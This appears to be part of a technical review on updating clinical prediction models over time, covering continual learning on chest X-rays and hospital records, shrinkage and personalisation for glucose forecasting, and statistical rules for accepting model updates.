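In *CARL-CXR*, Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested adapters on two large public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, both labelled for the same 14 findings. They froze a large image network and trained an adapter on MIMIC-CXR, then a second on CheXpert. A selector network chose an adapter for each image. To stop the selector forgetting the first collection, they stored summaries of images, called feature vectors, instead of the images. This reduces the privacy risk, but each vector still comes from one patient, so a hospital should not assume it is anonymous.

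The AUC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.752 before the second round of training. The table gives the AUCs afterwards.

| Method | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.645 | not reported |
| Distillation | 0.707 | 0.823 |
| CARL-CXR | 0.740 | 0.748 |
| Training on both together | 0.740 | 0.730 |

CARL-CXR forgot least, but distillation had a higher average across the two collections because it learned the second one much better. The paper overstates how much the other methods forgot. It reports drops in AUC of 0.133 for EWC and 0.072 for distillation, but the drops calculated from its own AUCs are 0.107 and 0.045.

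The selector was weak, choosing the right adapter for 3,383 of 5,159 MIMIC-CXR images and 432 of 668 CheXpert images. That is 65% overall, lower than the 75% the paper highlights, and guessing would give 50%. The paper's AUC of 0.75 for images of unknown origin leaves out the third of images that went to the wrong adapter. A hospital knows where its own X-rays come from, so it could use its own adapter without a selector. The experiment used only two collections and one random seed, so small differences between methods may be noise.

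Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, avoid changing any weights after the initial training. Their model turns each X-ray into a short list of numbers that reflects findings such as an enlarged heart. A second network, TabPFN, predicts the diagnosis by comparing a new patient's numbers with those of stored, labelled examples. When another hospital joins, the maintainer adds 16 X-rays with tuberculosis and 16 without to the stored examples.

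They tested the model on tuberculosis X-rays from four sources in turn. At the end, its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.749, and its measured forgetting was only 0.005. InfLoRA, which adds small sets of weights and restricts them to changes that interfere little with earlier learning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.814 with no forgetting, partly because it trained on all the data from each source. The frozen model had already been trained on other images from two of the four sources.

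A model with frozen weights can still forget, because adding new examples to its memory can change its predictions for old cases. In a test on handwritten digits, adding sixes and sevens to the memory cut accuracy on twos and threes from 80% to 56% in the worst run, mostly because the model started misclassifying twos as sevens. Adding cases of a new disease could similarly reduce accuracy on a similar-looking disease already in the memory.

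The model would also need recalibrating before anyone used its probabilities. Half of the stored examples showed tuberculosis, compared with 5.5% of test images at one source and 50% at another. If the model has learned the 50% rate from the stored examples, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 5.5% at the first source. The method also requires the hospital to keep the labelled X-rays for as long as it uses the model, and to share them if other hospitals use the same memory.

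### Hospital records and cancer survival

In *Tree of Concepts*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a model whose explanations would stay the same through updates. They fit a small decision tree, which sorts patients into groups by simple rules, and then freeze it. A neural network learns to predict each patient's group and, from that, the patient's risk. Updates change the network but not the rules.

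The model was tested on predicting in-hospital deaths, using 50,000 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database. It was trained in turn on four three-year periods from 2001 to 2012, and its AUC was measured separately on the newest period and on earlier ones.

| Model | Earlier periods | Newest period | Trained on all periods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no replay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
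| Boosted trees with replay | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Tree of Concepts with replay | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Tree of Concepts' advantage over boosted trees with replay is no larger than the standard errors of about 0.02. It also depended heavily on replay. Its AUC on earlier periods was 0.57 without replay and 0.68 with 512 stored stays. The result in the table required 8,192 stored stays, more than a third of the earlier training data if the periods were of similar size. A hospital allowed to keep that much could probably keep all of it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that privacy rules may prevent replay, and they warn that the scores from training on all periods together are not directly comparable with the others.

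The memory held equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived where possible, although only about 11.5% of patients died. Half of each training batch came from this memory, so the network may have trained on data with nearly twice the true death rate, which would make it overpredict deaths.

Bappi and colleagues built a survival model that uses scans, clinical records and DNA data. It combines EWC and replay with further penalties that preserve similarities between patients. They trained it on 3,358 patients with lung cancer, then added groups of 200 and 212. The C-index rose from 0.76 to 0.84, and the average error in predicted survival time fell from 189 to 140 days.

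These gains are weak evidence for continual learning. The added patients were the only ones with real DNA measurements, so ordinary retraining might have improved the model just as much, but the study did not compare the two methods. It also used the new groups both to update and to evaluate the model, and did not clearly describe which patients it held back. Validation loss fell from 1.26 to 0.03 after the update, which is a reason to suspect that the update and evaluation data overlapped.

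Some of the other figures are hard to believe. The paper defines forgetting as a drop in performance on old data and reports a value of 0.83 without continual learning. A drop that large in the C-index would mean that the model ended up ranking nearly all patients in the wrong order. Follow-up lasted up to four years, but the model predicts five-year survival. Its five-year Brier score of 0.244, which the paper calls excellent, is barely better than the 0.25 that comes from giving every patient a 50% risk.

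### A model built to need fewer updates

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, try to make a model last longer without updating. Their method, ADAPT, assumes that future relations between predictors and outcome will resemble a mixture of past and present ones. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a separate regression to each past period and to current patients.
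2. Form weighted averages of these models' coefficients, and keep those that still predict well enough for current patients held back from the fitting.
3. Choose the coefficients that give the smallest error in the worst case among the mixtures that remain.

Updating the model requires only the coefficients from past periods, so a hospital can delete old records or use results from another hospital without seeing its patient records.

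Xiong and colleagues used ADAPT to predict suicide attempts within a year among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. The data covered a change of diagnostic coding system and the start of the pandemic. The researchers tested models fitted in different years on patients in 2020. The average AUC was 0.881 with ADAPT, 0.846 when each model was fitted to all data up to its year, and 0.829 when each was fitted to its year's data alone. For Duke University's patients in 2020, the figures were 0.800, 0.771 and 0.758.

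Ageing here means the share of a new model's AUC above 0.5 that an older model loses. After eight years, the loss was 7.65% for models trained with ADAPT and 12.1% for models trained on all past data. If a new model had an AUC of 0.85, the older model would score about 0.82 with ADAPT and 0.81 with all past data, so ADAPT had a modest benefit over eight years.

ADAPT's assumption fails when a trend continues. If the diabetes coefficient was 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three successive periods, every mixture of them lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so a future value of 0.6 is outside the range. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would need other measures.

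The study also provides little evidence about calibration. For every patient who attempted suicide, the researchers sampled 20 who did not, which fixed the outcome frequency at about 5% every year and removed any real change. Yet changes in outcome frequency were the most common cause of drift in the 15 clinical studies covered by *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021). Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that measured it, while discrimination worsened in only three of 12. A hospital using ADAPT would still have to monitor the intercept and correct it when necessary.

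### When a hospital wants the model to forget

Continual learning benchmarks usually reward a model for keeping its performance on old data. Cho and colleagues define stability as the average score on all earlier periods. A model updated with data from 2012 therefore scores lower if it predicts badly for patients admitted in 2001, although it only needs to predict for new patients. If treatment has since removed the extra risk from diabetes, the correct update makes predictions for the old patients worse, and the benchmark counts this as forgetting.

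The order of the data can be just as artificial. In another test, Cho and colleagues trained their model on patients aged 18 to 39, then on older groups in turn, and measured how well it still performed on the youngest group. Hospitals admit patients of all ages every week, so this design creates a risk of forgetting that ordinary updating would not have.

Many benchmarks also mark when the data change. Van de Ven and colleagues note that some methods rely on these boundaries to decide when to update their memory or save a copy of the old model. Clinical drift often has no clear starting date. In the 2017 kidney injury study, incidence fell over nine years, and nothing in the data marked the end of one task and the start of another. Newer benchmarks allow gradual transitions, but usually still between a fixed set of tasks.

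A continual learning method generally determines how to change a model's weights once someone supplies a new dataset. A hospital still needs monitoring to detect a problem and a rule for deciding whether to act. Without those, a method that is good at retaining old knowledge could also preserve a fault in the model.

Even so, some old knowledge remains useful. A clinic in the hospital group may still use an old scanner, and the model has to work for its patients even if the latest training data came from a new machine. A rare disease may appear next month even if recent data contain no cases, just as some quarters of the lung transplant data contained no patients with a large rise in creatinine.

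Clinical data can also go back to earlier patterns, which Guo and colleagues count as a kind of drift. Respiratory infections, for example, return each winter, so a model updated only on summer patients could predict poorly at the start of the next winter. Retaining what the model learned from earlier winters should help, although van de Ven and colleagues say it is unclear how many existing methods would benefit when an old task recurs.

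A better test would weight each kind of patient by how many the hospital expects to see. Suppose an update raises accuracy by 2 percentage points on X-rays from the new scanner and lowers it by 10 on those from the old one. If the old scanner takes 10% of the images, the average gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points. The hospital may still reject the update because of the harm to patients at the old scanner, but that reason no longer applies once it retires the machine.

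### Retraining on all stored data

A simple alternative to continual learning is to keep the old data and retrain on everything. Van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners in industry tend to do this periodically, despite the cost. Retraining on everything gave the best results on the text datasets, but CARL-CXR did about as well on the two X-ray collections. Guo and colleagues describe a study in which updating a model by gradient descent on all historical data worked as well as refitting it on the same data. Access to the old data may therefore matter more than the training method.

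Retraining most clinical prediction models takes little computing time. The hospital with 20,000 admissions a year could refit its three-predictor kidney equation in seconds, and boosted trees on a few hundred predictors might take minutes. Even Bappi and colleagues trained their survival network on two desktop graphics cards, so retraining it on all 3,770 patients should have been practical. Saving a few hours doesn't justify the extra settings to choose and ways to fail that continual learning adds.

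Retraining on all the data can also preserve an obsolete relation. If five years of data come from before the treatment that removed the extra risk from diabetes and one year comes from after it, the refitted coefficient is still about 0.6. The maintainer can discount the old years with a forgetting factor or a shorter window, while keeping patients from the old scanner or with rare diseases at full weight. This is much harder with EWC, because its importance values do not show which patients they came from.

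Full retraining is sometimes impossible. A company may sell a hospital a trained network without the records used to train it, or a hospital may have to delete records after a set period. Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their data, so Zeng and colleagues consider sending a model from one hospital to the next for further training. The last hospital's patients then have the most influence on the model unless something prevents forgetting.

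Federated learning is an alternative for hospitals that can train a model together at the same time. *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends the weights to a central server. The server averages the weights in proportion to each hospital's number of patients and sends the result back for the next round. Because every hospital contributes to each round, no hospital's records become old data that the model no longer trains on. But the hospitals have to keep their records and take part throughout, and differences between their patients can still make the shared model worse for some hospitals.

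Retraining very large image or language models can also be too expensive, especially if a hospital wants frequent updates. Adapters look like the best option for these models. They did well in the text benchmark, a hospital knows which adapter to use, and it can remove one that performs badly without changing the original network.

A hospital that has only a trained network and data from its own recent patients should first try recalibrating the network's output, which requires none of the original training data. If the network has also become worse at ranking patients, the hospital can train an adapter and test it on recent patients from every scanner and ward where it will be used.

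## Adapting to a hospital or a patient without fitting noise

Adapting a model to one hospital or patient is difficult mainly because there is little data. A group of hospitals may record thousands of outcomes a year, but a small hospital records a few dozen, and most patients have the outcome once or never. With so little data, much of any apparent difference between hospitals or between patients is due to chance.

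### Changes that should leave a model alone

A change is non-meaningful if acting on it would not improve anyone's care. It may be measurement error, since two tests of the same blood sample rarely agree exactly. It may be ordinary fluctuation, as when a patient sleeps badly for two nights and then normally. It may also be real but too small to affect any decision.

Regression to the mean is easy to mistake for a real change. An extreme score probably includes some chance error in that direction, so the patient's next score tends to be closer to average. Suppose a symptom scale has a reliability of 0.84, meaning that 84% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between patients. A patient who scores 12 points above average should score about 10 points above average next time without having improved. A model that adapted to each score would treat these two scores as a deterioration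 followed by a partial recovery.

Glucose control can vary a lot from one week to the next. In *Personalized Forecasting of Glycemic Control in Type 1 and 2 Diabetes*, Cichosz, Hangaard and colleagues (2026) used 4,622 pairs of consecutive weeks to test a forecast that repeated the latest week's result. The correlation between forecast and result ranged from 0 to 0.38 across measures such as the share of time in the target glucose range. Even at 0.38, a patient whose time in range was 20 percentage points below average one week would be expected to be only about 8 points below average the next. Some of this variation may be real, because one of the two trials that supplied the data assigned most of its participants to a new insulin delivery system.

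### The reliable change index

The reliable change index measures whether a change in one patient's score is larger than measurement error would usually produce. For a scale with a standard deviation of 6 and a reliability of 0.84, a five-point change gives:

standard error of one score = 6 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2.4

standard error of a difference = √2 × 2.4 = 3.39

reliable change index = 5 / 3.39 = 1.47

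This is below the usual limit of 1.96. About 14% of patients whose condition had not changed would show a difference at least this large in either direction. Because scores are whole numbers, a change must be at least seven points to exceed the limit.

The result depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. For monitoring, it is usually better to estimate reliability from patients who completed the scale twice, a short time apart, because this counts day-to-day fluctuation as error. An estimate based on how well the questions agree with each other at one sitting counts that fluctuation as real change.

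The minimal important difference is the smallest change that patients consider worthwhile. Researchers often estimate it by asking patients whether they feel better or worse and comparing the answers with their scores. If it is four points, the five-point change would matter if it were real, but one pair of scores is not enough to establish that. Conversely, if a patient completes the scale 16 times in each of two months and the errors are independent, a two-point difference between the monthly averages has an index of 2.4, so the change is reliable but too small to matter to the patient.

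Both measures describe the patient's condition, which the model already takes as an input, so neither shows that the model's parameters should change. When the 80-year-old woman's creatinine rose on her second day in hospital, for example, the existing equation raised her predicted risk without any update. The parameters need changing for her only if her predictions are repeatedly wrong in the same direction even when the model uses her current measurements.

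### Shrinking a hospital's offset

Shrinkage means pulling an estimate from few data towards a more stable value. A hierarchical model does this by assuming that hospitals differ, but usually not by much:

logit p = η + u, where u varies between hospitals with mean 0 and standard deviation τ

Here η is the shared model's linear predictor and u is the hospital's offset, the amount by which its intercept differs from the average. The hospital's own patients give an observed offset, and the model keeps this share of it:

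share kept = τ² / (τ² + sampling variance)

At a risk of 10%, the sampling variance of a hospital's offset is about 1 / (n × 0.1 × 0.9) for n patients. With τ at 0.2, shrinkage keeps 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.028), or 59%, of the observed offset at a hospital with 400 patients, and 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.222), or 15%, at a hospital with 50. If the observed offset is 0.4 at both, local recalibration without shrinkage would raise a 10% risk to 14.2% at either hospital. With shrinkage, the risk rises to 12.3% at the larger hospital and 10.6% at the smaller one.

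The result also depends on τ, as this table of the share kept shows.

| Standard deviation between hospitals | 50 patients | 400 patients | 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 26% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 59% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 85% | 97% |

Statisticians estimate τ from the spread of the observed offsets, after subtracting the spread that chance alone would produce. With only five or six hospitals, the estimate is rough, so the maintainer should check whether the conclusions hold for a range of τ values.

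Shrinkage makes little difference to a large hospital. When τ is 0.2, the hospital with 800 kidney injuries a year keeps 97% of its offset after a year, and the one with 80 keeps 75%. After one month, the smaller hospital keeps only 20%.

Shrinkage reduces the average error across hospitals, but it undercorrects for a hospital that is truly unusual. If the true offset for the hospital with 50 patients is 0.4, the model will correct for only 0.06 of it on average. When the reason for the difference is known, the maintainer can add it to the model. The estimate for a small referral centre would then shrink towards the average for referral centres instead of the average for all hospitals.

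### Borrowing patients from other hospitals

A hospital can also use other hospitals' patient records to develop a model. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* simulated this in 2,592 scenarios, repeating each 200 times. It compared a model fitted only to local patients with models that also used outside patients. Some of these models were recalibrated to the local data, and others gave more weight to outside patients who resembled local ones.

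Using data from outside patients helped most when local data were scarce. It raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.04 when the two populations were similar and local and outside patients together only just met the recommended minimum sample size. With four times as many patients, enough for the local data to meet the minimum alone, the gain was less than 0.01.

The methods differed more when the outside population had a different patient mix, a higher event rate and a stronger effect of one predictor. The table shows the calibration slopes for that scenario, in which three-quarters of the patients came from the outside population. A slope of 1 is ideal.

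| Method | Median slope | Range of the middle 95% of repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Local patients only | 0.73 | 0.54–0.95 |
| All patients, intercept recalibrated | 0.75 | 0.67–0.83 |
| All patients, outside patients weighted by similarity | 0.81 | 0.69–0.93 |
| All patients, intercept and slope recalibrated | 0.95 | 0.72–1.24 |

Recalibrating the slope was best on average, but a hospital develops its model only once, and that model's performance could fall anywhere in that wide range. The study recommends weighting outside patients by their similarity to local ones, because hospitals seldom know how their patients differ from others. However, when one predictor differed greatly between the populations, the weights of all the outside patients fell to zero, and the method did no better than using local patients alone.

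The study also used Swedish registry data to predict cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of a heart attack. It combined 6,718 patients from Lund with 159,903 from other centres. The model fitted only to Lund patients had the lowest AUC and calibration slope. The paper reports that this model also had the lowest Brier score and treats that as a weakness, although lower Brier scores are better. The test resampled the same Lund patients instead of using later ones. Swedish hospitals follow national guidelines and treat similar patients, so borrowing from other centres may work less well where hospitals differ more.

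### Parameters that move over time

Patients also change, so a personal parameter that was right in January may be wrong by June. A common approach assumes that the true value moves a little between observations:

true level this week = true level last week + real change

observed score = true level + measurement error

The model then updates its estimate after each score:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observed score − old estimate)

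The gain, K, is the share of each surprise that the model treats as real. It depends on how large the real changes are compared with the measurement error. The table shows K after many weekly scores on the symptom scale, whose measurement error has a standard deviation of 2.4.

| Assumed standard deviation of real weekly change | K | Shift after one score that is 5 points too high by chance | Weeks to reflect four-fifths of a real, lasting change |
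|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.5 points | 16 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.3 points | 6 |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 3.2 points | 2 |

As with the windows and forgetting factors described earlier, no setting both adapts quickly and keeps the estimates steady. Once K has settled, the method is equivalent to using a forgetting factor of 1 − K, which is 0.73 in the middle row.

A single patient usually has too few scores to distinguish fast change from noise. The maintainer can instead estimate the typical speed of change from many patients' past records, by finding the value that best predicts each patient's next score. The estimate for a new patient starts at the population average and moves away from it as that patient's own data accumulate.

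This works for scores and laboratory values, but much less well for rare events. If patients' personal offsets for kidney injury had a standard deviation of 0.5, then at a 10% risk the model would keep only about 2% of the offset suggested by one admission. The best evidence on personal models therefore comes from conditions with frequent measurements.

### Personal models of glucose

A continuous glucose monitor takes a reading every few minutes, often 288 a day. People with type 1 diabetes use the readings to adjust their insulin, and many models forecast glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The standard measures of forecast error are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which penalises large errors more. Both are in mg/dL. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

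Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, measured how much personal data a model needs. They combined a neural network with a simple equation for the effects of insulin and food, and trained a separate model for each of 25 people. They tested every version of a person's model on the same final fifth of that person's record. The table gives the median absolute error.

| Personal data used | 30 minutes ahead | 60 minutes ahead | 120 minutes ahead |
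|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 27.2 | 34.4 | 42.4 |
| 3 days | 20.6 | 29.7 | 36.6 |
| 6 days | 19.1 | 28.0 | 32.9 |
| 10 days | 19.1 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| 15 days | 18.3 | 25.8 | 33.1 |
| About 22 days | 16.2 | 25.0 | 30.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the first three to six days of data. The later gains are harder to interpret because the shorter versions used the earliest days of each record. The 15-day version's data ended about a week before the test period, while the full version's data ran up to it. The full version also used a better method for deciding when to stop training, so some of its advantage may come from newer data or better training. The study did not compare personal models with a population model, so it does not show when a personal model becomes the better choice.

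Shen and Kleinberg (2025), in *Personalized Blood Glucose Forecasting from Limited CGM Data Using Incrementally Retrained LSTM*, tested repeated updating on longer records from two datasets, one of 126 people (median 276 days each) and one of 226 people (median 257 days). They retrained a neural network on each person's data one week at a time. They compared it with personal networks trained in the ordinary way on the first 70% of each record and tested on the last 30%.

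Weekly retraining reduced the RMSE at 30 minutes from 14.6 to 10.2 in the first dataset and from 17.8 to 13.4 in the second, compared with the same type of network without it. Training in weekly steps gives recent weeks more influence, which may explain part of the gain. But all the models were personal, so these results do not show an advantage over a population model.

Errors also fell as personal data accumulated, from 20.2 after one week to 15.6 after seven weeks in the same 126 people. The error after 80 weeks was 8.3, but only 39 people had records that long, and they may have been easier to predict. These errors are probably too low, because the day used to measure them also determined when training stopped.

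The software skipped retraining when a t-test found no significant difference between a week's average glucose and the previous week's. This cut training time by about a fifth without any measurable loss of accuracy. But the test is a poor guide to meaningful change. A week has about 2,000 readings, and each is close to the one before, so many trivial differences will be significant in a test that treats the readings as independent. The test can also miss a change in how a person responds to food or insulin if average glucose stays the same.

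### Personal models against population models

Comparisons with population models give mixed results. *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (2026) used equations describing how the body handles glucose. Replacing population values with personal ones for six parameters cut the average RMSE from 44.4 to 15.2. Personalising two more reduced it only to 14.9, so six well-chosen parameters gave nearly all the benefit.

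The population values were a weak baseline, with an RMSE of 45.9 at 30 minutes. In *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses different patients, repeating the latest reading gave an RMSE of 26.3, and the best population model gave 20.0.

In *Impact of Age Specialized Models for Hypoglycemia Classification*, Cinar and Maleshkova (2026) used a stronger comparator, a network trained on about 2,500 people of all ages to estimate how soon a person's glucose would fall to 70 mg/dL or below. They tested it on 40 people who were not in the original training data, most with about a year of records and some with more than three. They then trained it further on the first part of each person's record and tested both versions on the last 40%.

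Personal training slightly lowered the average F1 score, from 0.779 to 0.771. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct. Cinar and Maleshkova suspect that the network overfitted to patterns in the earlier data. Those data may also have been out of date, since the personal version received no updates during the test period, which lasted months, or more than a year for some adults.

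A model can also carry a summary of each patient forward in time without being retrained. In *Reliability-Aware Short-Term Glycemic Risk Prediction Using an Anchor Based Comparative Framework*, Khokhar, Gravino and Palomba (2026) tested such a model on 736 people, with no person's data split between the training and test sets. The model had the lowest average calibration error, but its predictive performance did not differ significantly from that of a network that used only the last six hours of glucose readings.

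These results are probably modest partly because a population model already receives personal information. The last few hours of readings show a person's current level and trend, which matter most for the next half hour. Personal parameters should help more when the forecast is longer or the inputs contain less information about the individual.

Average results can also obscure large differences between people. In *Predicting postprandial glucose excursions to personalize dietary interventions for type-2 diabetes management*, personal models trained on about six days of data predicted glucose rises after meals with a mean F1 score of 76%, but individual scores ranged from 20% to 100%. *Explainable hypoglycemia prediction models through dynamic structured grammatical evolution* found that personal models detected more low-glucose episodes, while a general model was as good or better at avoiding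 false alarms. It suggests models for groups of similar patients as a compromise.

*A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels* (Cinar, van den Boom and Maleshkova, January 2026) concludes that personal data improve performance but that population models are preferable because the quality of personal data is limited. A good population model is therefore a reasonable starting point, and a maintainer should personalise it only for patients whose later data show a benefit.

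### Wearables and pain

The evidence from other kinds of monitoring is weaker. Nicolaou, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting*, forecast steps, screen time and sleep for 200 people, using about 84 days of phone and wristband data from each. They report that training six population models further on each person's data reduced RMSE by 16% to 60%.

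Their detailed results for forecasts eight days ahead are less favourable. The error in sleep duration fell by between 35% and 51%, but the error in step counts ranged from 19% lower to 7% higher. The paper does not describe holding back a later part of each person's record for testing, so some of the gain may come from testing on data the model had already seen. In another dataset, with about 22 hourly observations per person, personalised training increased the error by up to 40%.

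*Uncertainty quantification in neural-network based pain intensity estimation* shows another drawback of having little data. Its 87 personal models gave wider prediction intervals than the general model. Their 95% intervals spanned 78% of the pain scale on average, which is too wide to be of much use for one patient.

### How overfitting shows itself

The clearest sign of overfitting is a gain that disappears in the patient's next period. Suppose a personal model fitted to January and February has 15% lower error than the population model in those months, but 2% higher error in March. The personal model has captured what happened in those two months but nothing lasting about the patient. For a fair test, the population model should be equally up to date. Otherwise the personal model may have lower error only because risk has changed for everyone and it was fitted to newer data.

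Parameter estimates that swing back are another sign of fitting noise. If a patient's parameter is constant, an estimate that is high by chance produces a rise followed by a fall. When the maintainer estimates each patient's parameter separately in three successive periods, the change from the first period to the second then has a correlation of −0.5 across patients with the change from the second to the third. If the parameter drifts at random and the estimation noise is small, the correlation is close to zero.

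Zhang and colleagues tested whether people kept the same rank order on each parameter across two successive recording periods. The order was fairly consistent for the glucose level a person tends to return to (a correlation of 0.68) and for the response to carbohydrate (0.76). It was much less consistent for the response to insulin (0.38) and the speed of return to the usual glucose level (0.29). The earlier period had no records of background insulin, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, it would be safer to let the usual glucose level vary between people and keep the insulin response closer to the population value.

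Random splits can hide overfitting by leaking a patient's future readings into the training data. Suppose a model forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead from readings every five minutes. A random split may put the 10:00 forecast in the test set and the 9:55 and 10:05 forecasts in the training set. The model has then trained on the glucose values at 10:25 and 10:35, which are usually close to the test value at 10:30. This leak inflates the test performance of flexible personal models the most.

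Nicolaou and colleagues checked their prediction intervals on a random split of sequences that overlapped in time, so the good coverage they report may not hold in later weeks. Shen and Kleinberg started each new user with a model from one of 20 people with long records, chosen for its accuracy on the new user's first day. They do not report excluding any of these 20 people who were also among the 126 test subjects, so some may have received a model already trained on their own data.

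Splitting each record by date avoids most of this problem, especially with a gap between the training and test data. Cinar and Maleshkova created this gap by dropping the last tenth of each person's training data. The test period also has to be long enough. *Intelligent glucose management in hospitalized patients* describes a common design that trains on seven days and tests on the next three, which cannot show whether a personal model will still work a month later.

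*MetaboNet-Bench* tests models separately on new patients and on later data from patients in the training set. Population models did slightly better on the known patients, but so did a method that only repeats the latest reading and needs no training. The known patients may simply have had steadier glucose. Any claim that training on a patient's earlier data improves predictions should include a comparison with an untrained method like this one.

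### Limits on adaptation

The simplest safeguard is to require a minimum amount of data before adapting the model. With τ at 0.2 and a risk of 10%, a hospital needs about 280 patients before its own data count for as much as the population average. Shrinkage already limits how much a smaller hospital's data can change the model, but a minimum also protects against a poor estimate of τ. For glucose, Shen and Kleinberg recommend an initial training period of two to five days for people with steady glucose and seven to ten days for those whose glucose varies more.

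The maintainer can also require a change to persist. If a patient's condition is stable, the chance that one follow-up score exceeds the baseline by more than the reliable change limit is 2.5%. The chance that two in a row do so is about 0.5%. This is higher than the 0.06% expected if the comparisons were independent, because both use the same baseline score, and an unusually low baseline makes both follow-up scores look high. Averaging several baseline scores reduces this problem.

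Limiting how much each update can change a model reduces the damage from a bad one. If a hospital's offset can move by at most 0.2 in log-odds a month, an error in one month's data can raise a 10% risk only to 12%. But the limit also slows corrections that are needed. If better care halves the odds of kidney injury, the offset has to fall by 0.7, which would take four months. Fixed bounds on the parameters can also prevent bad updates from doing too much harm. Zhang and colleagues set theirs so that insulin could never raise glucose in the equation guiding the neural network.

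Without that constraint, a neural network can wrongly predict that extra insulin will raise glucose. When Zhang and colleagues added a correction dose of insulin to the inputs at high glucose, their model's forecast fell or stayed the same in 85% of cases, compared with 11% and 1% for two ordinary neural networks with broadly similar accuracy. Pumps give more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so the ordinary networks had probably learned to associate insulin with high glucose. A personal model can learn one patient's treatment habits in the same way.

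Finally, the software should keep running the population model alongside the personal one. It can switch back to the population model when the personal one has done worse over a set period, or when the patient's data stop arriving. The change can also be gradual. For example, Khokhar and colleagues' model gives its stored summary of the patient less influence the longer it goes without new data.

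### When a patient suddenly gets worse

All these limits cause delay, and a patient who is deteriorating cannot wait for two monthly confirmations. Applying the limits to the model's parameters but not to its inputs solves much of this problem. A new creatinine result or glucose reading should change the prediction at once. Simple alarms, such as one for glucose below 70 mg/dL, should also work independently of any personal model.

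This answer fails when the deterioration changes how the inputs relate to the outcome. For example, an infection can make a person with diabetes less responsive to insulin. A model fitted to the previous month will then predict too large a fall in glucose after each dose, and strict limits on adaptation would prolong that error.

A hospital can reduce the risk by responding to the patient faster than it updates the model. On the symptom scale, a rise of 7 to 9 points could prompt a repeat questionnaire within days, and a rise of 10 or more, with an index of at least 2.9, could prompt a call the same day. Neither response requires changing the model's parameters. A report of suicidal thoughts needs a response whatever the total score.

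The model can also adapt faster when there is a known reason, such as an admission, an infection or a new drug. Raising the assumed standard deviation of weekly change from 0.25 to 2.5 would let the model reflect most of a lasting change in about two weeks instead of 16. The standard deviation should return to its normal value afterwards, or the model will start fitting noise again.

Where missing a deterioration is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital could let increases in predicted risk take effect immediately and require confirmation only for decreases. This makes the predictions too high on average, because chance increases take effect at once while chance decreases are delayed. It is safer to apply the rule to alerts instead, so that the risk estimate stays unbiased.

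## Testing a proposed update before accepting it

A candidate update, or proposed new version of a model, should pass an acceptance rule before it replaces the current model. This rule is a test that the team has fixed in advance. A common rule is to accept any candidate that scores better than the current model on validation data, meaning data from patients with known outcomes who were left out of the fitting. A better score is weak evidence that the candidate is better, because chance affects every score and teams usually pick the candidate with the highest one.

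### The best of many candidates

Suppose a team tries ten candidate updates to the kidney model, and none is truly better than the current version. Each measured difference in AUC has a standard error of 0.005. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear 0.008 better on average, and the best of 100 will appear 0.013 better. Candidates fitted to much the same data have correlated errors, which reduces the apparent gain. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten still appears 0.005 better on average.

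*BRIDGE*, the October 2026 paper mentioned earlier, measured how often such updates are accepted by comparing acceptance rules on 76 real datasets and clinical tasks and on 1,400 simulated tasks. An accepted update counted as a false improvement if it did no better than the current model on separate cases that were not used in the decision. When the rule was to accept any positive gain, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements, depending on the collection of tasks.

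Small gains were the least reliable. When the validation score rose by half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% of the accepted updates were false improvements, compared with at most 4% when it rose by more than two points. A gain of half a point is therefore weak evidence that an update improves the model.

### Using the same test patients again

A separate test set gives a fair test only once. If the team changes the model after seeing the result and tests it on the same patients again, later versions begin to fit the peculiarities of those patients.

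*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated an extreme case in which the original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer altered the coefficients of irrelevant predictors, kept any change that passed the test, and then moved the same coefficient further in the same direction. After 50 tests at the 10% significance level on the same 100 cases, the developer had approved at least one worse model in 75% of simulations. The tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025.

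Their remedy is to tell the developer only whether each candidate passed, and to divide a fixed error budget among the tests. The budget has to cover every candidate the developer might propose after each possible series of results. For 15 tests there are 2^15 − 1, or 32,767, such candidates, so dividing a 10% budget equally gives each one a significance level of about 0.0003%.

Few good updates could pass at that level. Feng and colleagues therefore carry the budget of each approved candidate over to later tests and account for the similarity between successive versions. The developer can also gain power by specifying an updating plan in advance and staying close to it. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, these changes raised the average number of approved updates from 2 to 5.5 and the final AUC from 0.75 to 0.80.

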